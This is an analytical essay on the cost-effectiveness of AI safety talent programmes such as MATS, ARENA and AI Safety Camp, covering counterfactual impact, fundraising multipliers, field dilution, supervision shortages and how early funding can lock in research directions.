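ARENA is a five-week course in London that teaches the programming and machine learning skills used in safety research. Its report on the May and June 2026 course compares surveys from the start and the end. The course had 571 applicants, and 26 people finished it. Their average rating of their own skill at evaluating language models rose from 3.7 to 7.3 out of 10. They guessed that learning the same material alone would have taken 9.6 weeks on average. If they are right, the course saved them an average of 4.6 weeks each, or 2.3 years in total. However, one participant said the main benefit was the structure and motivation to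 learn the material at all.

Six of the 26 ARENA participants had full-time jobs in AI safety lined up by the end of the course. ARENA reports that all six had their offers before the course began, so this 23 per cent rate is not evidence that the course led to jobs.

MATS runs longer fellowships in which established researchers supervise newcomers. In its summer 2026 announcement, MATS reported 446 fellows over four years, about 80 per cent of them now working in AI safety or security. Each fellow in the twelve-week summer programme received a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, so MATS spent at least $27,000 per fellow before housing, travel and staff. Nobody has measured what fraction of fellows were real additions to the field. If it was one in five, each additional researcher cost at least $135,000, and if it was one in two, at least $54,000.

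One would expect a programme as selective as MATS to have a high placement rate. In its summer 2026 round, it had about 2,200 applicants and made about 120 offers. In an earlier alumni survey, to which 46 per cent replied, 78 per cent of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This combined figure is hard to interpret, because someone who sees only a one-in-five chance that MATS was necessary can honestly answer "possibly".

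Thomas-Walters also points out that 30 per cent of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. She argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. That is plausible, but they may also have been willing to work unpaid because they couldn't get comparable supervision elsewhere. Either way, the stipend probably did little to attract them. MATS had already cut it from $40 to $30 an hour for winter 2023–24, after feedback from alumni.

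Kidd answered that MATS mainly aims to get strong people into the field sooner, and does not need to be the reason they were hired. In the survey, 10 per cent of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14 per cent said by one to six months. Getting people started sooner helps, but adds less work than bringing in new people. If BlueDot's other 85 people each started work six months earlier because of the course, that would add about 43 years of work, whereas twenty new people who each stayed for ten years would add 200.

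### From a budget to a researcher-year

AI Safety Camp is the best worked example because it has the most complete public figures. The table starts from the top of the proposed budget and the 8 people out of 101 whom Holton and Yagudin traced. The ten-year career is an assumption. The 20 per cent discount, which makes each year of research worth a fifth less than the one before, comes from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that has modelled field-building. The last two rows use invented numbers to allow for things that nobody has measured.

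| Step | Calculation | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One participant | $300,000 / 100 | $3,000 |
| One additional researcher | $3,000 / 7.9% | $37,900 |
| One additional researcher-year | ten years each | $3,800 |
| The same, discounted | ten years count as 4.5 | $8,500 |
| If half of the eight would have joined anyway | twice as much | $17,000 |
| If half of the rest took jobs that someone equally good would have filled | twice as much again | $34,000 |

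These figures leave out the researcher's pay. Holton and Yagudin estimated that the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individual researchers, spends about $80,000 a year to support each one. At that rate, ten years of pay would cost $800,000, compared with $37,900 for recruitment. A donor who paid for both would spend about $84,000 per year of research, while funding an existing researcher who needed the money would cost $80,000.

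Recruitment is therefore a good buy for the donor if few such people are left, if the recruit is better than they are, or if someone else pays the salary. Holton and Yagudin stress the last condition. If a government or company employs the recruit, the donor gets all the later research for "free".

To compare this with an invested dollar, a funder also has to put a price on a recruit. At the first section's invented price of $200,000, k is about 5.3 for a dollar spent on the camp. Including the last two rows of the table lowers k to 1.3, and also using the survey's rate of 1.6 per cent lowers it to 0.27. In the first section's example, field-building beat the market if k was above 0.64, so the evidence on one of the best-studied programmes is compatible with either answer.

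### The Center for AI Safety's models

In 2023 the Center published *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, which tries to compare very different programmes on one scale. Its unit is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is a year of work by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems hard to fool with manipulated inputs). Work by more capable researchers or on more relevant topics counts for more.

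Suppose a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2 per cent chance of becoming a research scientist, with or without the programme, and any who do would work for 58 years. The programme leads them to work on adversarial robustness instead of topics irrelevant to safety. Each student therefore adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the programme adds 11.6, at about $17,000 each. All of the programme's value here comes from changing what scientists work on, because it doesn't create any new ones.

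The full models add career stages, ability, time discounting and the chance of leaving AI research:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs added | Cost per QARY |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | $209,000 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | $52,000 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | $7,000 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | $2,900 |
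| Paying a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | $6,000 |
| Paying a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | $29,000 |

A QARY is a year of research adjusted for factors such as the researcher's ability and the topic's relevance. The scientist in the table produces 84 in one year of work because, in the model, she is ten times as able as the average researcher and her topic is ten times as relevant. The counterfactual is a guess too. The Center's staff and people who ran similar programmes estimated how participants' careers would go with and without each programme, often after "a short moment of thought". The Center did not discuss its figures for the Atlas Fellowship with that programme's main organisers.

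The ranking of the student programmes may still be useful, because most of the assumptions affect all of them. The absolute values are much less reliable. Allowing for time discounting, productivity and people leaving the field cuts the value of the undergraduate stipends by a factor of about 50. The Center applied the same approach to events for professionals and estimated 150 QARYs from a $5,200 social event at a machine learning conference. That is about $35 for a year of good research, which is hard to believe.

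The Center justifies its 20 per cent discount by saying that young research topics often grow exponentially, so starting one a year earlier might give it 20 per cent more researchers. This is close to Wage's haste consideration. Since the models assume that early work is worth more, their results can't be evidence for it. The assumption also lowers the estimated value of student programmes, because students take years to start producing research, while a scientist who gets a grant can begin at once.

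### Several programmes, one researcher

A funder can also ask people already in the field what brought them there. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026), by a member of Coefficient Giving's field-building team, describes two such surveys, from 2020 and 2023. In the 2023 survey, 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, listed the four most important influences on their careers. Sixty per cent named a programme or organisation that the team was funding. The most common answers were university groups (25 per cent), 80,000 Hours (20 per cent) and effective altruism conferences (12 per cent).

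This is good evidence that such programmes matter to the people who join the field, but it is less useful for estimating a return. The team found some of its respondents through the organisations it was assessing, and people who know that a funder is asking may think first of what it funds. More importantly, the survey leaves out everyone who went to a university group and then did something else, so we can't tell from it how much a group raises a person's chance of joining the field.

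The answers also show that several programmes can easily claim the same person. Marius Hobbhahn founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. Someone gave him Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015, and he studied machine learning to prepare for safety work. He received a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund in 2022 and joined MATS in 2023, and AI safety donors then gave Apollo its starting money. He says that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". MATS lists Apollo among the organisations its alumni founded, while AI Safety Camp's organisers list two Apollo founders and four Apollo jobs among their alumni's results.

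These claims can all be true. If Apollo needed the grant, the fellowship and the donors, then each of them made the difference. But adding the claims up counts the same result more than once. Suppose three programmes each spend $50,000 on the same person, who would have dropped out if any one of them had been missing. Each can report one additional researcher for $50,000, and a funder who adds up the reports will count three researchers for $150,000 when there is only one.

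The right cost is $50,000 for a donor who is considering one of the three programmes and knows that the other two will carry on regardless, but $150,000 for a donor who pays for all three. Coefficient Giving is often the second kind of donor, since it funds MATS, BlueDot, 80,000 Hours and many university groups. Programmes also overlap a lot. Eight of ARENA's 26 finishers already worked in AI safety or had come from fellowships.

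Coefficient Giving's field-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. At $37,900 per additional researcher, that would add nearly 4,000 researchers, more than three times the number McAleese counted in the whole field that year. Some of the money went to other risks, and some will take years to have an effect. Even so, the gap suggests that the average cost per recruit at a small programme is a poor guide to how many researchers large sums can add.

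### What would have happened otherwise

The number of graduates with jobs, which programmes often report, doesn't show how many people the programmes have added to the field. Thomas-Walters proposes counting a graduate as an addition only if they would not have reached the job without the programme and the employer would not have found somebody equally good.

Programmes could answer the first part by comparing the applicants they narrowly accepted with those they narrowly rejected. Many already score applicants, and a researcher could look up where both groups work 18 months later. But cohorts are small. If 80 per cent of 30 accepted applicants and 60 per cent of 30 rejected ones work in AI safety, the difference of 20 points has a margin of error of about 23 points. With 300 in each group, the margin would be about 7 points, so several programmes would need to pool their records.

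An organiser at ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, raised a different problem with comparisons near the cut-off: they leave out the best participants. The organiser thought that the best three often have more impact than the other twelve combined.

The second part of the test depends on how scarce good candidates are. 80,000 Hours thinks the best candidate is often well ahead of the next. When that is true, a programme that supplies the best candidate adds something even if someone else would have filled the job. In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 32 people said the fellowship had improved their skills, 30 that it had strengthened their résumé and 21 that they had gained a reference from their mentor. Better skills add to what the field can do, while a better résumé mainly helps one applicant beat another, though it may also save the employer time.

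In an earlier MATS analysis of its alumni, three people said they were working on AI capabilities, two of them at least partly on training new models at Anthropic. Whether a funder should count them as successes, losses or neither depends on what she thinks of safety researchers helping to build more capable AI.

Trammell's warning that recruitment diverts people from other work applies here too. A funder who counts all of a recruit's new work as a return is assuming that the work the recruit would otherwise have done was worth almost nothing by comparison. Trammell thought this assumption might be safe for the world's spending as a whole, but not for the people a movement is most likely to recruit. He offered this as an intuition and had not looked at detailed numbers.

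For one recruit, the calculation is:

value added = (chance she would not have joined anyway) × (value of her work in AI safety − value of what she would otherwise have done)

Suppose a programme recruits a researcher whose safety work a funder values at 100, and there is an even chance that she would have joined the field anyway. If her alternative was improving online advertising, which the funder values at zero, the programme has added 50 on average. If her alternative was preventing pandemics, which the funder values at 60, it has added 20. Counting her as one placement credits the programme with the full 100 in both cases.

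Neel Nanda, who now does safety research at Google DeepMind, nearly took a full-time job at the trading firm Jane Street. He had belonged to an effective altruism group at university, so he might have donated part of a large salary. His research could easily be worth more than those donations, but the value of the donations still has to be subtracted from the return on field-building spending.

Trammell's point also applies to the research that Holton and Yagudin call free. If a government pays the recruit's salary from a fixed budget for AI safety, it can't spend that money on another safety researcher. But if the government would otherwise have spent the money on something the funder doesn't care about, the research is close to free for her.

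### Raising money

Fundraising is easier to evaluate than recruitment because the result is already in dollars. Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* puts its costs that year at $2.3 million and the resulting value for effective charities at $16 million, a multiplier of 7. The previous edition, *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025), estimated a multiplier of 6. Giving What We Can attributes the improvement to growth, with new pledges to give 10 per cent of income rising by 24 per cent in 2025 and trial pledges by 43 per cent.

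Some of the assumptions changed more than the total did. The estimated value of a trial pledge more than doubled, to $5,000, because people who start with a trial and then make the full pledge keep to it much better than average. But people abandon the full pledge faster than the organisation had thought, though those who stay give more over time.

The average person who makes the full pledge will donate about $100,000 over a lifetime, but Giving What We Can claims only $15,000 of that, or 15 per cent, as effective giving that its own work caused. BlueDot credited itself with 20 people out of 105 (19 per cent), and Holton and Yagudin credited the programme they assessed with 8 out of 21 (38 per cent). All three estimates rest on judgement. Giving What We Can and BlueDot were assessing themselves, but they had little reason to be too hard on their own results, so it would be unwise to credit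 a talent programme with most of its placements until someone has estimated how many it caused.

Giving What We Can also recommends a standard value of $10,000 for the work of signing up a new pledger, and its partners can use the same figure. A shared convention makes it easier to divide the credit when two organisations have worked with the same donor, but AI safety programmes have no comparable convention.

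The multiplier of 7 is an average over past spending. In *GWWC's 2020–2022 impact evaluation (executive summary)*, Giving What We Can compared its results with a world in which it had never existed, and said it expected the return on an extra dollar to be "considerably lower". The average helps to show whether the organisation was worth founding, but a donor today needs the lower figure.

### A multiplier is not a growth rate

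Even if an extra dollar did raise seven, that alone would not be a reason to give early. Suppose Giving What We Can can still turn one dollar into seven in ten years' time. A donor who gives a dollar now sends $7 to charity. If she invests it at 7 per cent and gives the proceeds in ten years, she sends $13.80. Waiting yields 1.97 times as much, the same ratio as for a donor who gives directly to the charities, because the multiplier applies whether she gives now or later. The multiplier favours giving early only if the opportunity will get worse, or if some of the money raised goes on to raise more.

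The second possibility is compounding. With a multiplier of 7, each dollar spent on fundraising pays for more than a dollar of further fundraising if the new donors put more than a seventh of their gifts, about 14 per cent, back into it. If they put back 5 per cent, the first dollar leads to 35 cents of further fundraising, then 12 cents, and so on. The total raised levels off at about $10.80, compared with $7 if they put nothing back.

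The same reasoning applies to people. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* argues, much as Wage did, that a person who recruits an equally talented friend almost doubles her own impact. This effect compounds only if each recruit brings in more than one other person, on average.

Founders are the clearest evidence of such a second step. MATS reports that around 10 per cent of its alumni, about 45 people, have co-founded organisations. If each organisation had two of these alumni as founders, they started about 22. The technical organisations on McAleese's list average about nine staff, so these 22 might provide 200 jobs, or 0.45 per fellow.

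If one in five of those jobs brings in someone who would otherwise have stayed outside the field, each fellow leads to 0.09 further people, and one fellow becomes 1.1 once all the later rounds are added up. If all 200 did, the total would still be only 1.8. The number of founders per organisation and the one in five are both guesses, and some of the organisations are still growing. But without any other source of recruits, growth would compound only if founding organisations brought in more than twice as many people as the 200, all of them additional.

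AI Safety Camp has second-step results too. Its organisers list a founder of BlueDot among its alumni, and BlueDot has since taught thousands of people. If the camp is why that person entered the field, this case could be worth more than everything else the camp has done, but Holton and Yagudin did not assess it. Projects that grew out of the camp also raised about $600,000 in outside grants, but if the funders would otherwise have supported other safety work, those grants did not increase the field's total funding.

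University groups may have the best chance of compounding, because their organisers are often students the group recruited a year or two earlier. Gabriel Wu joined a handful of people who met weekly in a Harvard dining hall to discuss existential risk. He later directed the Harvard AI Safety Team and now works on alignment at OpenAI. Rachel Weinberg started a group at her own university, helped to run a conference and then founded another, The Curve.

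*The case for AI safety capacity building work* presents these stories as examples chosen from people who are doing well, so they can't show how common such careers are. The useful number would be how many people each organiser leads to become organisers who would not have done so otherwise, and no group appears to have published it.

Programmes have begun to aim at the second step directly. In autumn 2026 MATS added a track for people who want to found organisations or build the field. Each fellow gets $5,000 a month for living costs and $8,000 for computing. If MATS records whom these fellows recruit and what the recruits were doing before, it could eventually estimate the return on training a recruiter.

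## Does rapid growth lower a field's quality?

Training recruiters makes the field grow faster, and some people in AI safety think the field already grows too fast. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd recalls an influential 2022 memo that argued against "mass movement building" because it would dilute the field. If each newcomer adds less than earlier ones did, k falls, and 40 per cent annual growth in staff is worth less than it looks.

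Dilution can happen in at least three ways:

- Weaker recruits: the most able and committed people join first, so later recruits are less able or care less about the problem.
- Thin supervision: newcomers are as good as ever, but the field has too few experienced people to train and manage them.
- Blurred ideas: the field's ideas lose detail as they pass from person to person, and people end up working on something easier or less useful than the original problem.

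A fall in average output per person would fit all of these, so the evidence has to be more specific.

| Cause | What one would expect to see | What would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker recruits | New people do worse than earlier ones did at the same stage, even with equally good mentors | Stricter selection |
| Thin supervision | New people start out as strong but improve more slowly, and experienced people get less of their own work done | Slower growth, or more managers |
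| Blurred ideas | New people have the skills but explain the problem badly and choose projects that hardly bear on it | Better teaching, and more time with people who know the subject |

### Large fields and their famous papers

The largest body of evidence on growth and quality comes from science as a whole. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. It measured a field's size by the number of papers published in it each year, and also measured how often new papers disrupted earlier work. A paper is disruptive, roughly, if later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on.

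| Papers published that year | Share that disrupt earlier work | Share in the top 5% for disruption | Implied number in the top 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

The last column is the first multiplied by the third. A field a hundred times larger has about seven times as many highly disruptive papers, but they make up a much smaller share of its papers. These figures come from curves fitted across many fields, so they don't show what would happen to a single field that grew a hundredfold.

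The most-cited papers also become harder to displace as a field grows. The correlation between consecutive years' rankings of the 50 most-cited papers rises from 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in one with 100,000. Chu and Evans think that readers with too much to read rely on papers they already know, and that new ideas crowd each other out before any can spread.

That is a different problem from weaker recruits, and one of their findings helps to separate the two. Established scholars also cite the famous papers more when their field is large, and the field's size when they publish matters much more than its size when they entered. If weaker recruits were the whole explanation, established scholars should not have changed how they cite. The finding is closer to the problem of blurred ideas, because it concerns how ideas spread, but here old ideas become more entrenched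 instead of losing their detail.

Field size may not be the cause of slower progress. The main alternative Chu and Evans consider, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, is that a new field tries many approaches until it settles on a fruitful one, which then allows it to grow. They found that size mattered even after allowing for the passage of time, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out the alternative.

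Researchers probably publish far fewer than 10,000 AI safety papers a year, so the effect would be mild if AI safety were a separate field. But many of these papers compete for readers with the rest of AI research, which is among the ten largest subjects in the data.

### When the money stops growing

Between 1998 and 2003, the US government roughly doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, from about $14 billion to $27 billion. In *Be Careful What You Wish For* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2008), the economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen examine the effects. Adjusted for the rising cost of research, spending grew by 66 per cent. The number of biomedical papers from American labs kept rising steadily, but not much faster than before. Biology and medicine's share of American scientific articles did not grow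 between 1995 and 2005, although their share of the basic research budget had grown.

This suggests that the extra money bought less than the earlier money had. It isn't proof, because papers are a crude measure of research and nobody knows how many there would have been if the budget had grown more slowly. Some of the money went into more expensive projects. The Finch and Pea's *The state of R01 funding and how we got here* (2012) gives figures for the R01, the grant that typically allows a scientist to run her own lab:

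| | 1998 | 2009 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applications | 24,240 | 27,365 |
| Success rate | over 30% | 22.2% |
| Implied number of awards | over 7,200 | about 6,100 |
| Average yearly budget of a grant | $247,000 | $388,000 |

Fewer applications succeeded in 2009 than in 1998, even though the NIH had about twice as much money.

The worst strain came after 2003, when the budget stopped growing. By 2007 rising research costs had reduced its real value by 10.9 per cent. According to Freeman and Van Reenen's figures, spending that year was still nearly 50 per cent higher in real terms than in 1998, which doesn't support their claim that the loss largely undid the doubling. Young researchers were in trouble anyway, because universities had hired on the assumption that growth would continue, and many of the new posts depended on grants. The NIH cut new awards by 20 per cent between 2003 and 2006,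 yet researchers submitted more proposals, and by 2007 they were writing about two for every award.

Freeman and Van Reenen compare this to business investment, which depends more on how fast demand is growing than on its level. An invented example shows how hard this can hit newcomers. A field has 1,000 posts, 5 per cent of its people leave each year, and the number of posts grows by 20 per cent a year, so it needs 250 new people. If it then stops growing at 1,200 posts, it needs only 60 the next year. Openings have fallen by about three-quarters without a budget cut, while the training programmes still turn out 250 people.

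The doubling caused only some of the young researchers' problems. The average age at which scientists won their first R01 rose from 37.3 in the mid-1980s to 42.9 in 2005, and Freeman and Van Reenen say this trend began long before the doubling. Their evidence is about how badly research absorbs money that arrives quickly and then levels off. They don't show that the people hired during the boom were weaker.

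AI safety may be more exposed to this than medicine was, since nearly all of the expected rise in its 2026 grants comes from three donors. Freeman and Van Reenen recommend steadier growth, and suggest adding a little to each grant for a reserve that would support researchers when spending levels off. A large AI safety donor could do the same without needing Congress to act.

### Are newer AI safety researchers weaker?

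The MATS fellowship is the best test case because it has kept records on several cohorts. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, one reader said it was "very very obvious" that the median participant had been getting worse, and claimed that half of participants could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd replied that measures of technical ability had consistently risen. They could both be right, since a fellowship can attract better programmers who have thought less about AI risk.

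A third commenter, who had attended both the fourth and eighth cohorts, guessed that quality had gone down slightly. Fewer people impressed them in the eighth, though the fourth also had more people who were very incompetent. They thought the claim about existential risk was somewhat true, but that most participants were very concerned about it. Another reader suggested that the change happened because people who had cared about AI safety for years applied to the early cohorts, leaving fewer of them for the later ones.

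Mentors' ratings of MATS fellows show no decline in quality. Across the four cohorts before summer 2026, the average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10, and the share of fellows who scored 8 or more stayed at about 25 to 35 per cent (MATS, 2026). These ratings count against a large recent fall in quality, but they could easily miss a small one. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* warns that the measures differed between cohorts. The rating also averages technical skill with knowledge of AI safety and commitment to it, so a rise in one could hide a fall in another.

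Research output would be a useful check on whether quality falls as the field grows. MATS reports that its fellows have co-authored more than 160 papers, with over 7,800 citations, but these totals combine all cohorts since late 2021. The number of papers per fellow two years after each cohort finished would be easier to compare. Having experienced researchers grade work from early and late cohorts, without knowing which was which, would be even better.

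Kidd's main answer to the worry about dilution is that programmes can be stricter when more people apply. MATS has become stricter, accepting 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022 and, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 5.7 per cent in summer 2026.

Strictness helps only if a programme can tell who will do well. According to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, the information in applications explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in mentors' ratings in three cohorts of between 55 and 67 fellows each. Scores on a coding test helped to predict who got in, but had almost no relation to how mentors rated them afterwards. (The true figures are probably somewhat better, because nobody rated the applicants whom MATS rejected.)

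Even weak predictions of performance help to select better fellows when there are so many applicants. Suppose that ability follows a bell curve and applications explain 25 per cent of the variation in later performance. Accepting the top 5.7 per cent of applicants instead of the top 33 per cent then raises the fellows' average performance by nearly half a standard deviation. The fellows would be as good as before even if the average applicant got worse by the same amount. If applications explain only 8 per cent of the variation, the gain is about a quarter of a standard deviation.

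Programmes can also select for understanding. In 2026, MATS asked applicants to rank the risks from AI and compared their answers with a reference ranking. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors wanted 15.1 per cent of the applicants whose answers were closest to the reference and 3.8 per cent of those furthest from it. The number of kinds of AI safety experience an applicant listed made almost no difference. An ambitious applicant could learn the expected ranking without caring about it, so this is a better test of knowledge than of commitment.

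### Who supervises the newcomers?

Hiring managers described a shortage of supervisors to MATS. Such a shortage limits how fast a field can grow without losing quality, because a senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors well. Organisations therefore prefer people who need very little supervision, and they rely heavily on references from colleagues they trust. These are impressions from interviews, but simple arithmetic also shows why a fast-growing field would run short of supervisors.

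Suppose a field grows at a steady rate, everyone joins as a beginner, and nobody leaves. People need three years in the field before they can supervise others.

| Yearly growth | Share of people with under two years' experience | Beginners per experienced person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7% | 13% | 0.2 |
| 25% | 36% | 1.0 |
| 40% | 49% | 1.7 |
| 80% | 69% | 4.8 |

The 40 per cent row roughly matches recent growth in AI safety staff, and the 80 per cent row roughly matches growth in applications to MATS. If each experienced person can supervise three beginners, the field can grow by at most 59 per cent a year. If it takes five years to become a supervisor, the limit falls to 32 per cent. Many experienced researchers supervise nobody, which lowers both limits, but people who arrive with experience from other fields raise them. These limits apply to how fast the field can grow, not to its eventual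 size.

Some evidence seems to contradict the shortage of mentors. MATS expected to take 80 fellows for its winter 2024–25 programme, but 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for 223 fellows in total. Kidd writes in *AI safety undervalues founders* that mentor applications are growing 2.2 times a year, even faster than applications from fellows. In summer 2026 MATS had about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, so supervision was not thin.

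But guiding one person for twelve weeks is a much easier commitment than managing a junior employee for years, and MATS turns most would-be mentors away. The shortage appears when fellows look for jobs. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June. Only 6 per cent, or about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers, while 46 per cent had a senior title. The snapshot covers a single day, counts the leading AI companies separately and misses unadvertised jobs. Even so, the number of openings is very small compared with the roughly 2,000 research fellows expected to train this year.

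Organisations protect the quality of their own work by refusing to hire people they can't supervise. The people who can't get in then lose out, as do the donors who paid to train them. A funder who looks only at the quality of published research might see no decline, even as the return on her next training grant falls.

AI tools could make the shortage worse. Managers MATS interviewed said that experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while beginners often accept it. The managers also expect to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. If they are right, today's trainees may not get the experience they need to become supervisors.

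Growth also helps with supervision, because a larger field can support jobs specialising in it, which a field of thirty people could hardly do. Since winter 2022–23, MATS has employed staff who meet fellows one to one, help them with research strategy and sort out problems they wouldn't take to their mentors.

Managers can't speed up everything, though. Garrett Baker, replying to Kidd in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, pointed out that some research has to happen in sequence, so adding people to work in parallel doesn't finish it sooner. He thought a field with this problem should give up some growth to attract people who are better at sequential research.

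### Ideas that lose their detail

Well before AI safety's recent growth, effective altruists worried that ideas would be distorted as they spread. Vaughan (2017), in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, written for the Centre for Effective Altruism, compared careless outreach to the children's game in which a whispered message changes as it passes down a line. He used "fidelity" to mean how much of an idea's detail is preserved when it is passed on. Fidelity depends on how many ideas the speaker can convey, how deeply the speaker can explain them, whether the setting encourages people to change their minds, and whether the speaker finds out what listeners have understood.

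His example was earning to give. The original argument, set out in a 15-page philosophy paper and a 100-page thesis, covered questions such as whether someone else would do the job just as well and which career best suited a person's strengths. Newspapers reduced it to "Join Wall Street. Save the world." Many more people read the headline than the paper, but they learned a different idea. The Centre therefore became sceptical of mass media and came to prefer conferences and long conversations.

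If the model is right, the damage from rapid growth depends more on how people learn about a field than on how many do. A thousand people who each spend weeks with a good teacher may understand AI safety better than a hundred who read about it online. But *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* offers no data, and Vaughan was unsure whether dilution was a serious worry.

Speed matters too if newcomers learn mainly from people already in the field. At 40 per cent growth, half the people in the simple model above have been there for less than two years. Many of them would be learning the field's ideas from others who had only just learned them. A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* called this danger "Eternal September". The name comes from Usenet, an early network of online forums, where new students arrived each autumn and learned the customs from older users, until newcomers began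 to arrive all year round.

Another commenter had helped MIRI recruit at workshops between 2018 and 2020. The participant they most clearly influenced seemed uninterested in AI safety at first, then decided to work on it. A few months later, that person quit their job and went to OpenAI to make AI systems more capable. The commenter guessed that the workshops did more good than harm, but warned that the people who are easiest to persuade in a short conversation may be the most easily confused, and that recruiters rarely know them well enough to predict what they will do.

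This is one story, and the participant may have understood the argument but disagreed about what to do. It still illustrates that the return on a recruit can be negative.

### When dilution cancels growth

Kidd thinks that even if growth lowers the average researcher's quality, the larger field will probably achieve more. He also doubts that the average will fall, since most smart people don't yet work on AI safety. He acknowledges that he has an interest in the answer, because he helps run a programme that would grow. His reasoning about the field's total output is still right as long as newcomers contribute more than they take away from everyone else's work.

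Suppose a field has 100 people who each produce one unit of useful work a year. It then doubles in size, and each newcomer produces half a unit a year.

| What happens | Newcomers, each | Veterans, each | Total | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No growth | none | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Recruits are weaker | 0.5 | 1.0 | 150 | 0.75 |
| Supervision also takes a fifth of veterans' time | 0.5 | 0.8 | 130 | 0.65 |
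| Supervision takes half of veterans' time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Supervision takes a fifth, and blurred ideas cost everyone a quarter of their output | 0.375 | 0.6 | 97.5 | 0.49 |

Weaker recruits can cancel a field's growth only if some of them make other people less productive, by taking up their time or confusing the field about what to work on. Adding up contributions also assumes that many small ones can replace a large one. If progress depends on a few breakthroughs by exceptional people, a hundred average newcomers who take up a fifth of those people's time could set the field back even while the total contribution rises.

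A funder has to weigh a higher total against its cost. If newcomers cost as much as veterans, the field in the third row has doubled its payroll to get 30 per cent more work, so each extra unit of work costs more than three times as much as each original unit.

Those figures cover only the first year. If the newcomers learn to produce 0.9 units each and no longer need supervision, the total rises to 190, and the time spent supervising them may prove worthwhile. If a quarter of the output is still lost to blurred ideas, the total would be about 143, and more experience alone would not remove that loss.

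## Can early money fix the wrong research directions in place?

Even capable, well-trained researchers achieve little if they work on the wrong questions. Early funders can influence which questions a field takes up, which is partly why Soares wanted money early. But if funders choose badly, students and colleagues would carry on that choice just as they would a good one.

Suppose a field has 20 researchers working on approach A and 10 on approach B, and each group triples in size every five years by training students. After ten years, A has 180 people and B has 90. A funder who wanted two-thirds of the field to work on B could have achieved this at the start by persuading 10 people to switch, but now she has to persuade 90. Persuading one person at the start therefore has the same effect as persuading nine people ten years later, including the same harm if B turns out to be the worse approach.

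The value of her influence depends on how her judgement compares with the field's. Suppose the researchers, left alone, would settle on the better approach half the time. If she picks it 60 per cent of the time, she raises the chance of settling on it by 10 percentage points. If she picks it only 40 per cent of the time, k in the first section's formula can be negative, in which case she does more harm as the field grows faster.

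### How a direction lasts

In the example, students keep their supervisor's approach. Real students often do the same, because they learn its methods first and their early papers extend the supervisor's earlier work. MATS turns away most would-be mentors, so in choosing mentors it also chooses much of what the next cohort will learn to work on.

Inheritance alone would leave each approach's share of the field unchanged, but funders can widen the gap. They find a proposal easier to judge if it resembles something they have funded before, and the larger approach has more finished papers and more experts to vouch for it. Organisations are also slow to change direction, because a new agenda may mean dismissing the people they hired for the old one and explaining the change to donors. Some do change, but MIRI was already 24 years old when it closed its technical research programme in 2024.

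### When a leading scientist dies

The ideal test would remove a field's most influential people at random and see how its research changed. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, came close by studying premature deaths in the life sciences. Among nearly 13,000 elite scientists, they found 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. They mapped the small subfields each had been working in, using an algorithm that groups papers by topic and ignores who wrote or cited them. They compared those subfields with similar ones whose elite scientist was still alive.

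After a star died, papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison subfields. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent, and after five years this rise made up for the whole loss. It was largest among the papers that other scientists went on to cite most:

| Papers by people who had never written with the star | Change after the death |
| --- | --- |
| Least-cited quarter | −3% (could be chance) |
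| 75th to 95th percentile for citations | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

Most of the new papers came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its main questions but drew on newer ideas and mostly cited work from outside it.

The stars had not kept these people out by controlling money or journals. Only three of the 452 sat on an NIH grant panel in the five years before they died, and only three edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge such a prominent person. Outsiders' papers rose by 13 per cent after the death of a star in the more highly cited half of the group. After the other deaths they rose by about 4 per cent, which could be chance. The rise also seemed smaller in subfields whose members mostly wrote papers with one another, though that difference could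 be chance.

This is good evidence that leading people can delay new ideas, even in a research system far larger than AI safety. It is weaker evidence that they can keep a field working on the wrong questions, since the newcomers took up the same questions. The newcomers published less elsewhere, so science as a whole gained no papers. Azoulay and colleagues add that gatekeeping may even help a new field by giving people shared assumptions and methods to build on.

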